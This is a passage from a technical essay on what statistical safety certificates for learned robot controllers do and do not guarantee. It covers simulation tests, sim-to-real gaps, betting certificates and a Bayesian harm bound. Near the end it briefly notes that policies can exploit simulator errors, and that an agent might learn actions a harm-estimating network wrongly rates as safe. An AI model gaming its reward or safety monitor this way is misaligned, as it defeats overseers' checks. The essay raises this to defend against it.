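A high failure rate would almost certainly have caused a failure in 100 runs, and a very low one would do little harm. The worst case is a rate of about 1 percent, which gives a failure probability of 0.039 percent. An owner who had assumed that a faulty arm fails in one run out of ten would get 0.00003 percent from the same runs. That is more than a thousand times lower, entirely because of an assumption that the cautious owner did not make.

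Clean runs still help the cautious owner. The credence that the failure rate exceeds 1 percent is highest when the prior puts the remaining 10 percent of its probability just above that rate. Even then, the credence is at most 3.9 percent after 100 clean runs and 0.55 percent after 299.

The conclusion depends on which beliefs the owner can state. Suppose the owner is only 90 percent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and wants to know how probable a higher rate is after testing. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10 percent immediately above it. No number of runs can distinguish rates this close, so the upper limit on the probability of a higher rate stays at 10 percent even after a million runs without a failure. To lower that limit, the owner would have to state and justify a further belief,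 such as that there is some chance the arm never fails.

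## How certificates for learned controllers overstate assurance

The cautious owner in the last example had to state every belief behind the final number. Claims about learned controllers often omit such beliefs. A learned controller, or policy, is usually a neural network. Developers often train policies in simulation and use *domain randomization*, which means varying physical parameters such as friction and mass from run to run.

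Suppose a developer tests a finished policy on 1,375 new simulations, each with its own friction, payload and wind gusts, and the policy passes them all. The developer tells a customer that the customer's robot is "99% safe with 99.9999% confidence".

These figures come from $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$. The test supports a narrower statement, which covers only the program's simulations, not the customer's robot. If the policy failed on more than 1 percent of the simulations that the program generates, the probability of a clean result would have been below one in a million.

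### Four steps the test does not support

The robot has one friction coefficient and one set of motors, and its failure rate depends on them. The customer may still take the certificate's 1 percent as this robot's chance of failure. To justify that reading, the developer needs a reason to regard the robot as a random draw from the simulator.

The customer may also mistake 99.9999 percent for the probability that the robot is safe. The same 1,375 passes justify a violation level of 0.5 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, or a violation level of 2 percent with $\beta$ below one in a trillion. The developer can quote any of these pairs, but the choice does not change how safe the robot is.

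Multiplying the two figures gives 98.9999 percent. In scenario design, where the optimizer always returns a solution, this product is a valid lower bound on the probability, before any sampling, that the resulting design will meet its requirement on one further scenario from $P$. The product doesn't have this meaning for a finished policy that passed a test, because $\beta$ then limits how often a bad policy passes, which doesn't determine how often a passing policy is bad.

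The last unsupported step is to treat repeated runs, or copies of the policy, as independent. The robot's friction and the network's weights stay the same, so a fault in either is shared, as in the earlier examples of redundant units and copied networks. The developer can also make this mistake within the test. Suppose the developer drew only 55 sets of physical parameters and simulated 25 runs with each. That still makes 1,375 runs, but only 55 independent robots. At the same $\beta$, the clean result puts an upper bound of 22 percent on the share of robots that would fail at least one of 25 runs.

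### The same test in four situations

What the developer may claim depends on where the scenarios come from and what the customer will use.

| Situation | Supported claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Many robots that vary as in the simulator | At most 1% of runs across the fleet fail | Which robots fail, and how often each does |
| One robot, ranges chosen by convention | The policy fails on at most 1% of the weight that the developer assigned | Any probability for this robot |
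| One robot, scenarios from a posterior | Given the model, prior and data, credence that the next run fails is at most 1% | Whether the model and prior deserve belief |
| One robot, 1,375 clean runs on the machine itself | This robot fails on at most 1% of runs under the test conditions | Other conditions, later wear, other robots |

In every row, the confidence of 99.9999 percent still describes how the test performs over repetitions.

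The claim about many robots needs evidence that real robots vary as the simulated ones do. The drone certificate of Schnitzer and colleagues is a claim of this kind about days rather than robots. Even with that evidence, if the average failure rate is 1 percent, up to 10 percent of the robots could each fail on 10 percent of their runs.

To use the posterior, the developer has to measure the customer's robot, update a prior on the data and run new simulations. The original 1,375 simulations don't count because they came from a different distribution. The developer also has to justify the prior. Lefringhausen and colleagues, writing on glucose control, mention operational limits as one source of an informative prior, but a range alone doesn't determine a prior.

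Direct tests are the most convincing evidence for one robot, but developers rarely run many. At five minutes each, 1,375 runs would take about 115 hours. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one robotics team uses 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs for each task, policy and condition. If all 50 hardware runs succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates. At the developer's confidence of 99.9999 percent, the limit rises to 24 percent. The survey also warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation, which would make both limits less reliable.

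A rate from direct tests also depends on the mix of test conditions. In *HWAM* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy succeeded in 84 of 119 attempts at picking up candy, or 70.6 percent. Its success rate ranged from 41.7 to 95.8 percent across different parts of the workspace. An owner whose candy is always in the worst part should expect a rate closer to 41.7 percent, although that estimate is imprecise because it comes from few attempts.

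### What training adds

Once training ends, a policy is a fixed network whose weights may contain unknown faults. A different random seed might have produced a network with different faults. *HWAM* states that its confidence intervals do not measure variation across training seeds. An interval for one trained network is valid for that network, but a developer who retrains it needs a new test.

The test has to come after training because the bounds for scenario design are almost useless for a large network. Even if training were a convex problem, which it isn't, the simpler condition given at the beginning would require about 200 million scenarios for a network with a million weights, while a test of the finished network requires 1,375.

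Training can also exploit errors in the simulator, because it rewards any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulator omits a delay between a command and the motor's response, for example, a policy may learn to react so sharply that the real robot would oscillate. All 1,375 test simulations omit the same delay, so passing them is no evidence against this fault. A hand-designed controller can have the same fault, but a search over a million weights has many more ways to exploit such an error.

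### Certificates from simulation

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combine training and certification of policies for a quadrotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. Their method trains a policy on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a random starting state and a sequence of disturbances, then tests it on new ones. If the policy fails, the method adds the failures to the training set and tries again. If the policy passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states and repeats.

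They describe the result as "formal probabilistic guarantees on both safety and a performance lower bound". At $\epsilon = \beta = 1$ percent, the guarantee limits the share of simulated scenarios in which the final policy breaks a safety constraint or falls short of its certified performance. This is a useful test of the policy, because four policies from standard reinforcement learning had converged in training but still broke the constraints in 7 to 20 percent of scenarios on the enlarged region for the cart.

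The certified distribution is less suitable for an unknown but constant simulator error. The more robust version of the method adds fresh Gaussian noise to the observations and commands at each time step, whereas a motor that is 1 percent too weak has the same error at every step. Over 100 steps, independent errors of typical size 1 add up to about 10, but a constant error of size 1 adds up to 100. Feedback corrects part of both, so the difference in the robot's motion may be smaller. Still, passing tests with fresh noise doesn't show that the policy can handle a constant error of similar size.

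The starting states are drawn from a uniform distribution, so each part of a region counts in proportion to its volume. For the drone, the final region has 224 times the volume of the initial one, which therefore makes up only 0.45 percent of it. A policy could fail from every state in the initial region and still satisfy the 1 percent limit on the final one. Curcio and colleagues address this by also testing the initial region separately, where they find no violations.

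The number of attempts matters as well. Each test uses new scenarios, but the method keeps trying until a policy passes. Suppose that 20 policies in a row have violation probabilities just above the limit, and that each has a 1 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 18 percent. An engineer can prevent this by making the test stricter with every attempt. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use a suitable schedule for repeated sampling in a different problem. They allow an error probability of

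$$\beta_t = \frac{6\beta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

at step $t$. Their sum never exceeds $\beta$, however many steps there are. With a total $\beta$ of 1 percent and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the twentieth attempt would need 1,104 clean scenarios instead of 459, which is cheap in simulation.

Curcio and colleagues also ran their final policies on real machines, including tests with a large fan blowing at them. The policies did well, but the certificate does not cover these trials. The policies from the first stage of training are more revealing. Each had passed verification on the initial region, but on the cart, the version trained without noise failed to stabilize the pole, and on the drone, neither version completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator.

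Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to real machines. That is plausible, but a larger region alone doesn't establish how a policy will behave when the dynamics differ from the simulated ones. The failures may have occurred because the machines left the initial region, because the dynamics were different, or both, and the certificate covers neither possibility. They list "tighter links between statistical verification and real-world guarantees" among their aims for future work.

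### Measuring the gap between two models

Researchers can also use a simulator to measure how far a simpler model departs from it. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) compare a mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator that contains random noise. For every state and command, they bound the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state. They then design a controller that tolerates differences up to that bound.

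A failure of an earlier method motivated Sangeerth and colleagues. When they ran that method's controller 1,000 times from the same starting point, a small wheeled robot collided with obstacles in 44 runs. The method's formal guarantee didn't apply to these runs because its bound treated the simulator as deterministic, although the simulator was random.

The newer guarantee is that the specification is "satisfied in the high-fidelity simulator with high confidence". To apply it to a real robot, the engineer also has to assume that the simulator closely approximates reality. Sangeerth and colleagues state this assumption, but no number of simulator runs can test it.

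Two details also limit the guarantee within the simulator. The bound concerns the average next state, so a guarantee for individual runs must also account for their random deviation from that average. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation from an average, to one state-command pair at a time. A robot passes through many states, and the bound must hold at all of them together. If the chance of error were 0.1 percent at each of 100 pairs, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 10 percent.

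### Certificates from real trials

Simulations can also make real tests more efficient without replacing them. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, let an imaginary gambler bet against each possible value of a robot's average performance. For a candidate failure rate $\mu$, the gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Write $y_t = 1$ if real trial $t$ fails and $y_t = 0$ otherwise. After each trial the wealth becomes

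$$M_t(\mu) = M_{t-1}(\mu)\,[1+\lambda_t(\mu)(y_t-\mu)],$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the outcome. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The method excludes every $\mu$ for which it does reach 20, and reports the range of the remaining values.

At the candidate rate $\mu = 0.1$, a gambler who stakes everything on success multiplies their wealth by $1/0.9$ after each clean run and reaches 20 after 29 clean runs, but loses everything at the first failure. A gambler who stakes half as much needs 56 clean runs but loses only half of their wealth at a failure. Chen and Weng choose the stakes using a collection of simulators, giving more weight to those that predict the real outcomes well.

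The wealth depends only on real outcomes, so coverage holds "regardless of simulator quality", though a poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval. In the paper's experiments, the method's intervals were about 52 percent narrower on average than those of the comparison methods, and about 32 percent narrower with at most 30 trials. The tester can also stop at any time, whereas stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level of an ordinary interval for a fixed number of trials.

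Like any direct test, this certificate can apply to one real robot if the trials are independent and resemble later use. It doesn't account for variation among robots the laboratory never tested.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also combines many simulated trials with a few real ones, and it states that the probability in its confidence level is "defined over the draw of the empirical evaluation sample". The developer in the audited claim could have avoided one misreading by similarly stating what the 99.9999 percent is defined over.

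### Posteriors chosen for convenience

An engineer can learn the robot's dynamics from data and draw scenarios from the learned model, instead of testing a policy in a hand-built simulator. Common models are a Gaussian process and an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The spread of the ensemble's predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

The same Gaussian process can support quite different guarantees. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) puts a Gaussian process prior on a robot's equations of motion and chooses commands that satisfy a safety condition with a required probability under the posterior. That probability is a credence if somebody holds the prior. The paper chooses the form of the covariance partly because it keeps its structure when data arrive and takes about as much computation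 as a simpler model. These are sensible reasons for choosing software, but they aren't evidence about the robot. The paper leaves a frequentist version to future work.

Tokmak and colleagues, like Prajapat and colleagues, treat the unknown functions as fixed and use the Gaussian process only to calculate intervals around them. They need to know a norm that limits the functions' roughness, and they must be able to sample the measurement noise. If the value used for the norm is too small, the intervals will be too narrow.

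The violation level for one experiment also isn't automatically a limit for a whole series. The scenario program bounds the noise in one experiment with probability at least $1-\nu$, but the interval after 50 experiments uses the noise bounds from all 50. If each bound fails with probability 1 percent, independently of the others, at least one fails with probability 39.5 percent. The interval may still contain the truth even if a bound fails, because the other bounds usually leave some room.

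A short calculation shows how much a convenient prior can matter. A Gaussian process often has a *length scale*, which determines how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become nearly unrelated. Suppose the true function comes from a Gaussian process with mean 0, variance 1, length scale 1 and covariance $e^{-r^2/2}$ at distance $r$. An engineer measures the function exactly at one point and predicts its value at a distance of 1, using the same type of covariance but possibly the wrong length scale.

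| Length scale the engineer assumes | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 4 | 42% |

With a length scale of 4, the engineer expects the function to change little between the two points, so the interval is much too narrow. Drawing a million scenarios from this posterior wouldn't correct the error, because they would all rely on the same length scale. More measurements can help the engineer estimate the length scale, but only if the function behaves similarly where the robot hasn't been yet.

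A more basic problem with an ensemble of five networks is that it contains only five learned systems to sample. A policy that works on all five will pass every random draw, whether there are five draws or 1,375. Even if the real robot were exchangeable with the five networks, it would have a one-in-six chance of being the hardest of the six systems. The networks also share training data and often structure, so they may all make the same mistake.

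The experiments described earlier give no general reassurance. The least-squares designs of Micheli and Lygeros sometimes exceeded their failure limit, and Lefringhausen and colleagues tested their barrier certificates on only one true system.

### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often try to separate aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty by a formula. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual version:

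$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x,\theta) + I(y;\theta).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the outcome and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The term $H(y \mid x,\theta)$ is the average unpredictability within each candidate model, which researchers treat as aleatory uncertainty. The term $I(y;\theta)$ measures how much the candidates disagree, which researchers treat as epistemic uncertainty. The paper notes that this decomposition has recently drawn criticism and that other researchers have proposed an alternative based on variances.

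An example with robots shows one difficulty. Suppose half the robots in a fleet have worn grippers that always drop a certain parcel, while the others never drop it. Engineers train five networks on data from the whole fleet, but the data don't record wear. All five correctly give a drop a probability of 50 percent. Because they agree, the formula assigns all the uncertainty, one bit, to the aleatory term and none to the epistemic one.

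That is reasonable for someone who uses a different robot from the fleet on every run. But the owner of one robot gets the same outcome every time, so a single run would remove the uncertainty. The formula is the same for both users because it includes the model's inputs and parameters but not what stays fixed in use. An engineer who reads the aleatory term as irreducible would see no reason to inspect the gripper.

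The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also in dispute, as the titles of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicate. Another recent paper's title calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable". Developers can write a certificate before this dispute is settled by stating directly which quantities change between runs and which stay the same.

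### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

Averaging over a posterior can hide an improbable but dangerous possibility. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead look for the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the data. They want a check that an AI system could apply before each action, based on an upper bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory.

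Let the candidate theories have prior weights $P(i)$, and let $i^*$ be the true one. Each theory gives a probability for the data and a probability of harm for each proposed action. After the data $Z_{1:t}$ have arrived, rank the theories by posterior weight. Let $I_\alpha$ contain every theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

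$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid i^*, Z_{1:t}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I_\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm} \mid i, Z_{1:t})$$

for every action and at every time $t$.

The proof resembles the one for betting. When the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior weight doesn't increase on average. The probability that the weight ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is therefore at most $\delta$. As long as the weight stays at or above that value, it is larger than $\alpha$. The true theory then belongs to $I_\alpha$, because the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the maximum over $I_\alpha$ is at least the value for the true theory.

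The probability $1-\delta$ is over data from the true theory, so the guarantee holds for one fixed but unknown world, whether or not that world was drawn from the prior. The true theory must, however, be on a countable list and have positive prior weight. A continuous prior over friction gives each value zero weight, so an engineer would have to replace it with a list, and the real value might lie between two entries.

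The prior also determines how cautious the check must be. With 1,000 equally weighted friction values and $\delta = 5$ percent, $\alpha$ must be below 1 in 20,000. Suppose one theory has a posterior weight of 0.5 percent and predicts that a crash is certain, while all the others predict no harm. The average probability of harm is 0.5 percent, which would satisfy a limit of 1 percent, but the cautious bound is 100 percent, so the check would forbid the action. If the prior weights are unequal, the engineer must also know a lower limit on the weight of the true theory without knowing which theory it is.

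Bengio and colleagues prove another result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit on the probability of harm. The result doesn't require choosing $\alpha$, but it doesn't specify how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume independent data.

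They tested both checks in a simple simulated game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten binary digits determined the average reward for each action, so there were 1,024 equally likely theories. An agent tried to earn a high reward, but a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the check based on $I_\alpha$ prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

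The experiment also compared the estimated probability of harm with the true one. For actions whose true probability of harm was 50 percent, the estimates were usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. Overestimates were still common across all actions, but they came mostly from less dangerous ones. A good overall score can therefore hide errors for the actions where they matter most. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which at $\delta = 5$ percent requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1 in 20,000 here too. A developer who raises $\alpha$ above that limit to get a more useful agent loses the guarantee.

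Even when a check used the true theory to calculate the probability of harm, allowing up to 10 percent for each action led to many explosions. If every action had a 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be 93 percent. This calculation multiplies the chances of avoiding an explosion on each action, which is correct here because the theory is known and the randomness in each reward is independent.

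Bengio and colleagues list several problems that a practical version would have to solve. It would need an efficient way to compute the posterior and search for cautious theories, and it would have to limit how many harmless actions it rejects. If a neural network estimates the probabilities, the formal bound doesn't cover the network's errors, and an agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe. The same concern applies to a policy that learns to exploit its simulator.

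### What a certificate must state

Readers can avoid most of these misreadings if the developer supplies four pieces of information. Some robotics papers already report part of this information. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, explains that its intervals cover variation from a finite number of trials but not uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the model version or the protocol. The developer could fill in the following entries for the audited claim.

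| Item | Entry for the customer's robot |
|---|---|
| What the developer sampled | 1,375 independent simulations, each with new friction, payload and wind |
| Why that distribution | Ranges from data sheets, sampled uniformly by convention and not fitted to measured robots |
| What stays fixed in deployment | The network's weights, this robot's friction and motors, and any error in the simulator |
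| Which probability is a credence | None, because nobody has stated a prior for this robot |

The first entry should also include how many policies the developer tested before one passed and whether any test scenarios had appeared in training. If the developer samples from a posterior instead, the last entry should identify whose prior was used and which data updated it. For direct tests, the entry for what stays fixed should include the robot, and the developer should describe the trial conditions.

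Using the entries in the table, the developer could write to the customer: "Our policy passed all 1,375 simulations, which were drawn from ranges we chose. If it failed on more than 1 percent of such simulations, the chance of passing them all would have been below one in a million. We have not measured your robot and do not give a probability that it will fail."
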